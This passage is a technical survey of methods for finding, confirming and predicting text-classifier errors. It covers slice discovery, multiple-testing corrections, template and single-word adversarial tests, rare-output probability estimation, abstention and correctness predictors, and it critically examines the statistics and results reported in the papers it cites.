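The simplest slices come from metadata, such as the date of a review or the type of product. A program calculates the error rate for each value and then for combinations of values. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which presents a program that finds kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another, cites Slice Finder (2018) as an early example. SliceLine (2021) speeds up the search with linear algebra.

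*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists decision trees and lattice searches among the methods for structured data. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data by the property that best separates errors from correct outputs. A lattice search starts with single conditions, such as "written on a phone", and adds others. The number of candidate groups grows quickly with each added condition. Ten properties with five values each give 50 groups with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three.

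These searches need only the classifier's outputs, but free text has no ready-made columns of properties. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for slice discovery on text, therefore defines 38 features. Some are grammatical, such as negation and tense, and others concern the content, such as the religion of the people mentioned.

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presents PREMISE, a method that searches directly for combinations of tokens that distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. PREMISE chooses patterns by minimum description length. It includes a pattern only if doing so shortens the description of the data by more than it takes to describe the pattern. This keeps the list short and removes near-duplicates. The method works with any text classifier.

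### Clusters of similar texts

A list of features can miss errors that nobody anticipated. Other methods turn each example into a vector and look for areas where errors concentrate. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) summarises several of them. GEORGE compresses the classifier's own representations to two dimensions and clusters the examples within each label. Spotlight looks for a dense area where the loss (how wrong the predicted probabilities are) is high. Domino uses a separate model, CLIP, to place images and phrases in the same space. It groups images with similar content and similar mistakes, then retrieves phrases close to each group.

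Edisa, the method that Hua and colleagues propose, shows how errors can enter the clustering. It records three things for each text: a compressed representation Z, the classifier's probabilities p, and the difference E between the right answer and p. If the right label is "positive" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.2, then E is (0.8, −0.8). If the classifier gives it 0.9, E is only (0.1, −0.1). The program assumes that each of these quantities follows a bell-shaped distribution within a slice S, and assigns the text to the slice with the highest value of

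P(S) · P(Z | S)^γ · P(E | S)^λ · P(p | S)^μ

The exponents set how much each quantity counts. A large γ produces groups of similar texts, but these may contain few errors. If λ is large, the groups consist of errors that may have little else in common.

Hua and colleagues tested Edisa on nine datasets with classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The program learned its slices from labelled validation data and then flagged texts in test sets without seeing their labels. The table gives the average share of flagged texts that the classifier had labelled wrongly, and the same share for the texts on which it was least confident and for texts drawn at random.

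| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Picking the texts that the classifier was least confident about found errors at a higher rate than Domino did, without any slices. Edisa did better than both on average, but some of its advantages rest on few texts. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, BERT had misclassified 24 of the 38 sentences that Edisa flagged, compared with 21 of the 38 that BERT was least confident about. Edisa's results also depend heavily on its settings. Raising γ from 0.15 to 0.2 on this dataset lowered the share of flagged sentences that were misclassified from 63% to 50%.

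In a harder test, Hua and colleagues checked whether Edisa's error slices matched groups of errors with a known cause. They built datasets around errors that share one feature, such as negation. On average, 59% of these errors ended up in the slices, but they made up only 19% of the texts there, so someone reading a slice would have trouble guessing the feature.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

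DISCERN, the method of Menon and Srivastava, uses language models to put the common feature of a cluster into words:

1. An external embedding model turns the validation texts into vectors, and the program clusters them.
2. The program keeps the clusters whose error rate is above the classifier's average.
3. One language model, GPT-3.5, describes what the texts in a cluster have in common.
4. A second one, Mixtral, checks which texts inside and outside the cluster fit the description.
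5. The first model revises the description until it fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside, with at most five revisions.

In a dataset of news articles, one cluster with many errors included reports about a court ruling on blocked websites and a regulator's claim to authority over internet telephony. The resulting description covered debates over legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors. Such articles are easy to put in the wrong category because they are about technology as well as politics or business.

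The check in step 4 ensures that the description fits the cluster, but it does not test whether the classifier makes more errors on other texts that fit the description. A cluster of 50 articles about internet law could contain 20 errors by chance, and the description would still be accurate.

### How many slices look bad by chance

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10%, and a program reports a slice of 40 texts with 12 errors. One would expect four errors. If the texts in the slice are no harder than the rest, the probability of 12 or more errors is

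Σ_{k=12}^{40} C(40, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(40−k) ≈ 0.0004

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of 40. This looks like strong evidence, and it would be if someone had chosen the slice before seeing the errors. But if the program examined 10,000 independent candidates of this size, about four would look at least as bad by chance, and the probability of finding at least one is 98%. Overlap between the candidates does not change the expected number, but it makes the false slices appear in bunches, such as "short reviews" and "short reviews of films".

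The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, keeping the risk of even one false slice below 5% means accepting a slice only if the probability of getting at least that many errors by chance is below 0.000005. A slice of 40 texts then needs at least 15 errors, so the slice with 12 errors is rejected even if it is real.

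The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false slices, but on average they make up at most about 5% of the slices it accepts. It sorts the m candidates by probability, from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th probability is at most 0.05 · k/m, and accepts the first k candidates. The slice with 12 errors is accepted if at least 77 of the 10,000 candidates have a probability no larger than its own.

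The same problem arises when a program looks for the cause of a slice. Hua and colleagues link a feature to a slice if the feature is more common there than elsewhere and a test gives a p-value below 0.05. With 38 features and 20 slices, there are 760 tests. Even if no feature were related to any slice, about 38 tests would give a p-value below 0.05, roughly half of them because the feature is more common in the slice. Without a correction for the number of tests, the program would report about 19 meaningless causes.

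These corrections assume that the program chooses its candidate groups without using the errors. Domino and Edisa use the errors to form their groups, so the binomial calculation does not apply to them. In the extreme case, a program could put 40 randomly chosen errors into a group and report an error rate of 100%.

### Confirmation on new texts

For every method, the remedy is to settle on the description of a slice and then test it on texts that were not used in the search. Suppose 40 new texts fit the description. The probability of eight or more errors among them is only 4% if the slice was a product of chance, but 94% if its true error rate is 30%. Requiring eight errors would remove most false slices and keep most slices that are as bad as they looked.

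New texts also give a less biased estimate of a slice's error rate. A program selects slices for their high measured error rates, so those rates are too high on average. For example, a slice of 40 texts with a true error rate of 20% may have been selected only because it happened to contain 12 errors instead of the expected eight.

Confirming that a classifier does badly on a slice takes more labelled data. If the slice makes up 40 of 10,000 texts, finding another 40 members takes about 10,000 more texts. It takes less work to search unlabelled texts for matches and have people label only those. A program can find the matches if the slice is defined by a rule about words, but if it is described in ordinary language, a person or another model has to decide which texts fit, preferably without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong.

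In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. *UNMASK* then tests each pattern for an association with each label on one part of the data, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple tests, and repeats the test on the other part for confirmation.

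UNMASK looks for associations with the correct labels rather than with errors. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" with an odds ratio of 2.86. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. A classifier that relies on this word will tend to mislabel non-contradictory pairs that contain it, and those pairs form the error slice.

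The association doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the word. UNMASK therefore uses GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that they lose the pattern but keep the right label, and measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in MNLI and RoBERTa on six, so the same dataset can lead to different error slices in different classifiers. For sentiment classification, the test found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. But the test depends on another language model to judge whether the rewriting preserved the meaning. If that model misses a change of meaning, a correct response to the new text may look like reliance on the pattern.

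### Slices from human answers and from concepts

Some slices are easier to recognise than to describe. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a person judges whether selected texts belong to the same slice. The method trains a small classifier on these judgements and uses it to select the next text to be judged, typically the one it classifies with the least certainty.

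The researchers tested this on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The slices were predefined groups, such as comments about women or comments that readers disagreed with. The program received internal values of Llama-3.1-8B, either directly from a layer or as features from a sparse autoencoder, so this approach needs white-box access. A few hundred answers were enough to recognise slices about identity with high accuracy. The "disagree" slice was harder to recognise, probably because its comments have few words in common. The table gives the best results for that slice.

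| Input | Small classifier | Accuracy | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer values | neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Layer values | support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Autoencoder features | neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Autoencoder features | support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The 250 answers are 2% of the 12,504 available. But each row reports the method's highest test accuracy, and picking the best of many results overstates how well the method works. The autoencoder helped the simpler classifier but not the neural network. More importantly, the experiment measured how well the program recognised members of a known group, not how often a toxicity classifier fails on that group, so it tests only the part of slice discovery that comes after someone has thought of the right group to look for.

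CB-SLICE describes each slice using the concepts from which the classifier computes its labels. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have defined and then computes the label from those concepts alone. For example, a text classifier might first predict whether a text "mentions a refund" and whether it "contains a negation". For misclassified examples, CB-SLICE finds the concepts that change the model's output most when altered. It then clusters those examples by their scores for these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect membership in it.

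Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE only on images. Each of their four datasets contained groups on which they expected many errors, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many of that slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table gives the average share for models that learned concepts and labels together.

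| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 83% | 62% | 18% |
| Faces | 84% | 64% | 41% |
| Cats and dogs | 91% | 86% | 84% |
| Sums of two digits | 100% | 41% | not reported |

CB-SLICE also found a mistake that the researchers had not planted. The model that added two digits often read a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave a total of 5 instead of 6. The cause was immediately clear because the concepts were "3 on the right" and "2 on the right".

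The high scores show that the method can recover groups people already knew about, but not how many unknown groups it misses. Even the known groups are only roughly groups of errors, because the models labelled about 80% of the land birds over water correctly. The method also needs labels for every concept, and before it could analyse an existing BERT classifier, someone would have to build a concept bottleneck around the classifier or train a new model. Testing on images is typical of the field, since benchmarks for slice discovery mainly use image classification (*GH-ESD*, 2025).

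The methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need.

| Method | How it forms a slice | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder, SliceLine | combinations of recorded properties | outputs |
| PREMISE | combinations of tokens | outputs |
| Domino | clusters in another model's representations | outputs |
| DISCERN | clusters in another model's representations, with a written description | outputs |
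| GEORGE, Spotlight, Edisa | clusters in the classifier's own representations | internal values |
| CB-SLICE | clusters of concept scores | a model built around concepts |

White-box access is needed only to get vectors from the classifier itself, since every other step uses texts, labels and outputs. Grouping texts by these vectors can put together texts that a reader would not consider similar. This may help to find the errors, but it makes the groups harder to describe.

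### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it, because developers act on a description of the errors rather than a list of examples. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions, using 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and wrote down, for each group, where the model seemed to fail. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

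The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for the object. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of these, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

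Slices that looked coherent were no more reliable than others. On average, students found that their description fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot, and about nine of the random errors. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all slices from the two methods.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this follows from the way the methods work. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 reviews about refunds and a classifier gets 100 of them wrong, which is no worse than its average error rate. A method that looks for similar errors can return 20 of those 100. A reader will see that all 20 are about refunds and wrongly conclude that the classifier has trouble with refunds.

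The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each slice. All three described one slice as broccoli on pizza, but they gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

Gregory Plumb, a co-author of the study, also led the work on PlaneSpot, one of the methods criticised. He and his colleagues propose tools that let users test a description of a slice immediately and see examples that contradict it, and they do not recommend giving up slice discovery. They also suggest that different descriptions of a slice can be useful if a team discusses and checks them all.

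Written descriptions may help readers agree on what a slice contains. Menon and Srivastava gave 24 participants either texts from a cluster with many errors or DISCERN's description of it, then asked them to judge whether new texts had the same characteristics. Those with descriptions were right in 79.2% of cases, compared with 62.5% for those with examples, and were slightly faster. But the study scored judgements by whether the text came from the cluster, not by whether the classifier got it wrong, so a clear but false description of the classifier's weakness could score just as well.

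### Whether a repair moves the errors

The crudest way to correct a slice is to change the classifier's label for every text in it. With two labels, this helps only if the classifier is wrong on more than half of the texts. In the slice with 12 errors among 40 texts, it would correct 12 errors and create 28. On QNLI, a task about questions and answers, Edisa flagged 313 of 5,463 test texts for the BERT classifier, which was wrong on about 60% of them. Changing all 313 labels would correct 188 errors and create 125, raising accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points.

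Retraining is less direct, and its side effects are harder to predict. Menon and Srivastava cite He and colleagues, who found that training methods that favour difficult groups improve performance on those groups but lower overall accuracy. So Menon and Srivastava added data instead. They had a language model write new training texts that fitted DISCERN's descriptions, then retrained a small BERT-like classifier on the enlarged dataset.

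With 1,000 new texts generated using the cluster descriptions, accuracy on the news articles rose from 75.8% to 83.4%. When the language model imitated texts from the clusters without a description, accuracy rose to 80.7%. On a dataset of questions, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79.2% with descriptions and to 78.0% without them, so most of that gain came from having more training data. Menon and Srivastava appear to have measured these gains on the same validation texts in which they found the clusters, so the gains on unseen texts may be smaller.

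The results for tweets about COVID suggest that repairing some errors may have caused others. In the clusters that the researchers tried to repair, the median error rate fell from 72.7% to 27.8%, but overall accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%. If the average error rate in these clusters fell as much as the median did, clusters making up about 3% of the data would account for the whole gain of 1.4 points. If they make up more than that, the classifier must have become worse on the other tweets. With 500 new texts instead of 1,000, overall accuracy was higher, at 51.6%.

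A repair based on a false description is riskier still, because it wastes effort on a group that had no problem and, as Johnson and colleagues point out, may make the model worse on others. Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining on patterns the classifier did not rely on brought no improvement. For patterns it did rely on, their repair raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test set designed to expose such shortcuts.

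To see whether errors have moved, one has to run the old and new classifiers on the same new texts and count both the errors corrected and the errors introduced. If a repair corrects eight errors in a slice of 40 texts but causes 20 new ones among 9,960 others, the slice improves by 20 percentage points while the classifier as a whole gets slightly worse. The new errors may themselves form a slice. Muse and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which a change to a system fails if performance drops on any slice. Their method, CASPER, runs a few examples from each slice after the change and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have become worse. In tests on systems that repair software, CASPER found the affected slices sooner than checking them in random order did. With many small slices, however, some will appear to get worse by chance, so this comparison needs the same correction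 for multiple tests as the original search.

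## Finding and predicting errors beyond the labelled data

Developers can take slices only from texts that someone has collected and labelled. To look beyond these texts, they can write new test texts, estimate how often errors occur in unlabelled texts, or train a second program to predict whether each output is right.

### Tests from templates and paraphrases

The most laborious part of making a new test text is labelling it, and a template lets its author label many texts at once. Filling the template "The {noun} was not {adjective}" with 50 nouns and 40 negative adjectives, such as "bad" or "dull", gives 2,000 sentences. Once the template's author has decided that phrases like "not dull" count as praise, the correct label for every sentence is "positive".

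CheckList, a testing method from 2020, made such templates popular. Some of its tests compare the output with a stated label, as in this example. Invariance tests make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city's name with another, and check that the predicted label stays the same. Directional tests make an edit that should move the output in a particular direction. For instance, adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the score more positive.

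A contrast pair is two texts that differ by a small edit but have different correct labels, such as "The film was bad" and "The film was not bad". Contrast pairs can reveal errors that an invariance test would count as successes.

A template test shows exactly how a classifier handles the sentences the template generates, but passing it is weak evidence that the classifier can handle other phrasings, such as "I can't say the film was bad". Language models can write more varied tests. VentureBeat's *Researchers develop sentence rewriting technique to fool text classifiers* describes an early example with news topics. The classifier labelled "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" as "World", but the paraphrase "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership" as "Business".

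If two texts have the same meaning and only one label can be right for it, a classifier that labels them differently is wrong about at least one of them. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes how researchers at MIT use another language model to check that the meaning is the same. As with the rewritten texts in UNMASK, some of the reported errors may be mistakes by this second model rather than by the classifier.

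### Single-word changes

The MIT researchers found that many texts that fool a classifier differ from the original by only one word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how often each word in a classifier's vocabulary can change the label. It defines a word's flip capability as the share of correctly labelled texts that have at least one position where substituting that word changes the label.

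This was computed exactly for two BERT classifiers by trying every word at every position. A news text of 43 words has about 1.3 million versions with one word replaced, and checking them took 12 minutes on average. The whole measurement took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews.

| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a text | 43 words | 32 words |
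| Texts that 95% of the vocabulary can flip | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
| Texts that the top 0.1% of the vocabulary can flip | up to 38.7% | up to 49.4% |
| Pairs of a text and a word in which the word flips the text | 9.1% | 16.2% |

According to Chandler, one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all flips in some applications. The paper's figures don't support this. One-tenth of 1% is about 30 words, and even if each could flip every text, together they would account for at most 1.1% of the flips in news and 0.6% in reviews. The weakness is spread over most of the vocabulary. The "almost half" probably comes from the 49.4% of reviews that such a word can flip, which is not its share of all flips.

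The most influential words don't define an error region either. A text counts as flipped if inserting the word at even one position changes its label. If a word can flip 49.4% of reviews but works at only one of 32 positions in each, inserting it at a random position changes the label only about 1.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology. But the rule "the text contains 'online'" also covers many real technology articles, which the classifier may well label correctly.

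Flip capability also counts replacements that reverse a text's meaning and so may make the new label correct. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second search that selected altered texts for fluency and similarity to the original. It succeeded for 82.7% of the correctly labelled news texts in the test set and 93.5% of the reviews. Human judges found that the original label still fitted 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered reviews, so about one in eight of the apparent errors on news texts may not be errors. The influential words are most useful for choosing which real texts to check. A developer can collect texts that contain these words, have people label the texts, and check whether they form a slice.

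With white-box access, the program can use gradients to try the most promising replacements first, which makes the search much faster. The program stops after a fixed number of failures in a row, so a flip may exist even if it finds none.

The largest change to an input that is proved safe can be much smaller than the smallest change a search finds that alters the classification. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) measured both on small networks that classify film reviews. With one set of word vectors, the proofs covered changes to a word's vector up to an average distance of 0.018, while the search put the average upper limit on the safe distance at 0.951. The true average safe distance could lie anywhere between these two figures.

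Xu and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on altered texts. For film reviews, the share of text–word pairs without a flip rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training reviews, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test reviews. The retrained classifier therefore resisted single-word changes much better in reviews it had trained on than in others. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.7% to 87.5%.

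### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling measures how common errors are without describing where they lie. Suppose people check a classifier's labels on 3,000 texts, drawn independently from those it receives, and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)^3000

The probability of seeing no errors in the sample drops to 5% at p ≈ 0.001, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, the classifier would make about 1,000 errors in a million inputs from the same distribution. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

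To lower the bound to one in a million, people would have to check about three million texts and find no errors. At 30 seconds per text, checking 3,000 texts takes 25 hours, and checking three million takes 25,000 hours. The texts must be new, as when confirming a slice, so the developers can't use the same texts to choose the threshold τ.

The bound also fails when the inputs change. Let P(x) be the probability of receiving text x when the sample is drawn, and Q(x) its probability later. The bound applies to the total of P(x) over the error region E, but the later error rate is the total of Q(x) over E. For example, a spam filter may mislabel every message containing a phrase that occurs in one message in 2,000. A sample of 3,000 messages has a 22% chance of containing none with that phrase. If the phrase later appears in a fifth of all messages, the error rate rises to at least 20%, even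 though the classifier and E have not changed.

If no text has become more than c times as likely, the new error rate is at most c times the old one. With c = 10, a bound of 0.1% on the error rate would become 1%. But nobody can know c in advance, and there is no such limit if someone deliberately looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Errors are easier to predict on more inputs of the same kind than on inputs of a different kind. An error with a one-in-a-million chance per input will almost certainly occur at least once in ten million inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to estimate how such risks grow with the number of queries. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

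### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that an ordinary sample would almost never contain one. They used transformers with one, two and four layers that predict the next token of a text, and estimated the probability that a particular token gets the highest score on inputs from a given distribution. For a classifier, the corresponding quantity is the probability that an input gets a particular label. If every input has the same known right label, the probability of a wrong label is an error rate. For example, if a program generates only spam, the probability of the label "not spam" is the classifier's error rate on those inputs.

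Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model gives the output exactly when two particular words occur in the first two positions. If each word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 there, the output has a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling might instead draw each word half the time, so that a quarter of the samples give the output. Each of those samples gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, so the estimate is a quarter of that, which is again one in a million. A few hundred samples are then enough for a good estimate, but the method first has to find which words matter. Wu and Hilton used gradients for this.

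Their second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of an output without needing to find any input that produces it. One version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's last internal representation for each of a set of ordinary inputs, splits each representation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the output requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The inputs would contain about six or seven of each, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the output, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, and the estimate can be badly wrong if they aren't.

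Wu and Hilton tested tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, and limited each method to 65,536 model calls. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a bell curve fitted to the scores. The bell curve was barely better than a well-chosen constant.

This ranking relies on a correction that a real user could not make. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, for which the researchers' measure of error is undefined, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that anyone who knew those probabilities would not need an estimate. They use a measure that also works for zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate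 is than an overestimate.

They also propose a method, GA-AMLS, that reaches the rare output in stages. It fits a distribution to the model's representations, keeps those that come closest to producing the output, varies them, and repeats. If a tenth of the representations pass each of six stages, the estimated probability of the output is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

On the same models and distributions, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no suitable input. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better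 because it erred on the high side. QLD might therefore be preferable for ruling out a dangerous error, and GA-AMLS when every alarm has to be investigated.

These methods are still far from measuring the error rate of a real text classifier. Wu and Hilton drew every token independently, so their "English" inputs are lists of unrelated words, and we can learn little about reviews or e-mails from a probability over such lists. QLD and GA-AMLS also count representations that may not belong to any text, which is another form of the embedding gap. None of these methods supplies the right labels. Wu and Hilton suggest using a language model to judge whether an output has an unwanted property, but then the estimate includes the language model's errors.

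Their models are deterministic, so chance enters only through the choice of input. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies randomness in the output, when a model samples its answer to a fixed prompt token by token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a prompted classifier that answers with one token gives the probability of a label directly. If it first writes out its reasoning, the probability of the label is a sum over all the reasoning texts it might have written, and there are far too many to list.

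### Confidence and abstention

An estimated error rate doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the label of a particular text. The simplest guide is the classifier's confidence, which is the softmax probability of the chosen label. If the confidence is below a limit, the program can abstain and pass the text to a person. Coverage is the share of texts that the classifier still labels, and risk is its error rate on those texts.

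A risk–coverage curve shows how risk and coverage change with the limit. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 texts, and the texts are sorted from highest to lowest confidence.

| Coverage | Texts labelled | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 7 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 800 | 45 | 5.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

Leaving the least confident fifth of the labels to people removes 55 of the 100 errors. The risk would stay near 10% at every coverage if confidence were unrelated to correctness, and would be zero up to 90% coverage if every correct label had higher confidence than every wrong one. Two errors remain even among the 200 most confident labels. A sentiment classifier that has learned to associate "bad" with criticism may be very confident that "not bad film" is negative, so abstaining when confidence is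 low would not catch that error.

A classifier's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are correct, for example if about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 80% are right. A classifier can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident on a slice of the data if it is underconfident elsewhere.

### Asking the model about its answer

A classifier trained to predict whether another classifier's output is right can use more information than a single confidence score. Developers run the original classifier on labelled texts, record whether each output was right, and train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict this from the first one's internal values.

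*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) tests an alternative for prompted models that doesn't need access to their internal values. After the model answers, a program called QueRE asks it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" The program records the probability of "yes" for each question, along with a few confidence scores and, for tasks with fixed answers, the probabilities of the possible answers. A linear predictor trained on these numbers then estimates whether the answer is right. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the program can estimate them by asking repeatedly, which lowered AUC by less than 0.02 in one test.

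Sam and colleagues used three sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all older than the leading models of 2026. For the Llama models, they could compare QueRE with linear predictors trained on the model's last hidden state or on its scores for the whole vocabulary. The table gives some of the results as AUC, with right answers as the positive examples and 0.5 as the result of random guessing.

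| Task | Llama 3 model | QueRE | Hidden state | Vocabulary scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, open answers | 8B | 0.948 | 0.652 | 0.563 |
| SQuAD, open answers | 70B | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.698 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 70B | 0.901 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Commonsense questions | 8B | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.888 |
| WinoGrande, whom a pronoun refers to | 8B | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.596 |
| DHate, toxicity | 3B | 0.799 | 0.961 | 0.936 |
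| DHate, toxicity | 8B | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| DHate, toxicity | 70B | 0.790 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

QueRE did much better than the white-box predictors on questions with open answers, but the results were mixed on questions with fixed answers. It did clearly worse on toxicity, the task most like those of the classifiers discussed so far. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, QueRE reached about 0.75 on toxicity but only about 0.68 on Natural Questions, where it scored slightly lower than a simpler method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

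When there are only two labels, knowing that an output is wrong reveals the right label. The perfect score on toxicity therefore means that the largest model's hidden state and answer were together enough to find the right label for every test text, including those the model had labelled wrongly. In such a case, it makes more sense to train a classification head on the hidden state than to prompt the model and predict its mistakes.

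A method can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. On BoolQ with the 8B model, QueRE had an AUC of 0.840, but only 44.6% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong. On toxicity, this share was 74.7% for the 8B model and 78.5% for the 70B model.

How well these predictors work also depends on the distribution of inputs. Sam and colleagues trained predictors for the 70B model on one set of open questions and tested them on another. QueRE's AUC on Natural Questions was 0.896 after training on SQuAD, compared with 0.953 after training on Natural Questions. Its AUC on SQuAD was 0.793 after training on Natural Questions, compared with 0.894 after training on SQuAD. The hidden-state predictors' AUCs fell to 0.49 and 0.50 when tested on the other dataset, no better than guessing.

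Sam and colleagues use the model's answers to the follow-up questions only as numerical inputs to the predictor, not as explanations. They found that even unrelated text in place of the questions drew useful information from the model. The method requires a model that can answer questions. A fine-tuned BERT can only output its labels, so predictors for it have to use its confidence or internal values.

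### Where the predictor is wrong

A predictor of correctness gives less information than a description of the correct region. The texts x whose score c(x) is above some limit form an input region. As with the region of an autoencoder feature, we can run the program to check whether a given text is in this region, but that doesn't show which kinds of text the region contains.

The predictor is also wrong on some texts. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 texts, and the predictor flags 150 texts, 60 of them correctly. The other 90 are false alarms, and the 40 errors it missed are among the 850 texts that the user trusts. The error rate in those 850 texts is 4.7%, compared with 10% across all 1,000. A second predictor could look for the missed errors, but it would make mistakes too.

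Rare errors are the hardest to train a model to recognise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary samples, so there are few examples to train on. Templates and paraphrases can supply more examples, but only of errors that someone already suspects.

Developers can use a sample to put an upper bound on how often the predictor lets errors through. They fix the threshold on c(x), draw 3,000 new texts that the predictor accepts, and have people check the classifier's labels. If all the labels are right, the error rate among accepted texts is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound can be much lower than the classifier's overall error rate because the predictor has removed the doubtful texts. It holds only while the distribution of inputs stays the same, and the rejected texts still have to be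 labelled some other way.
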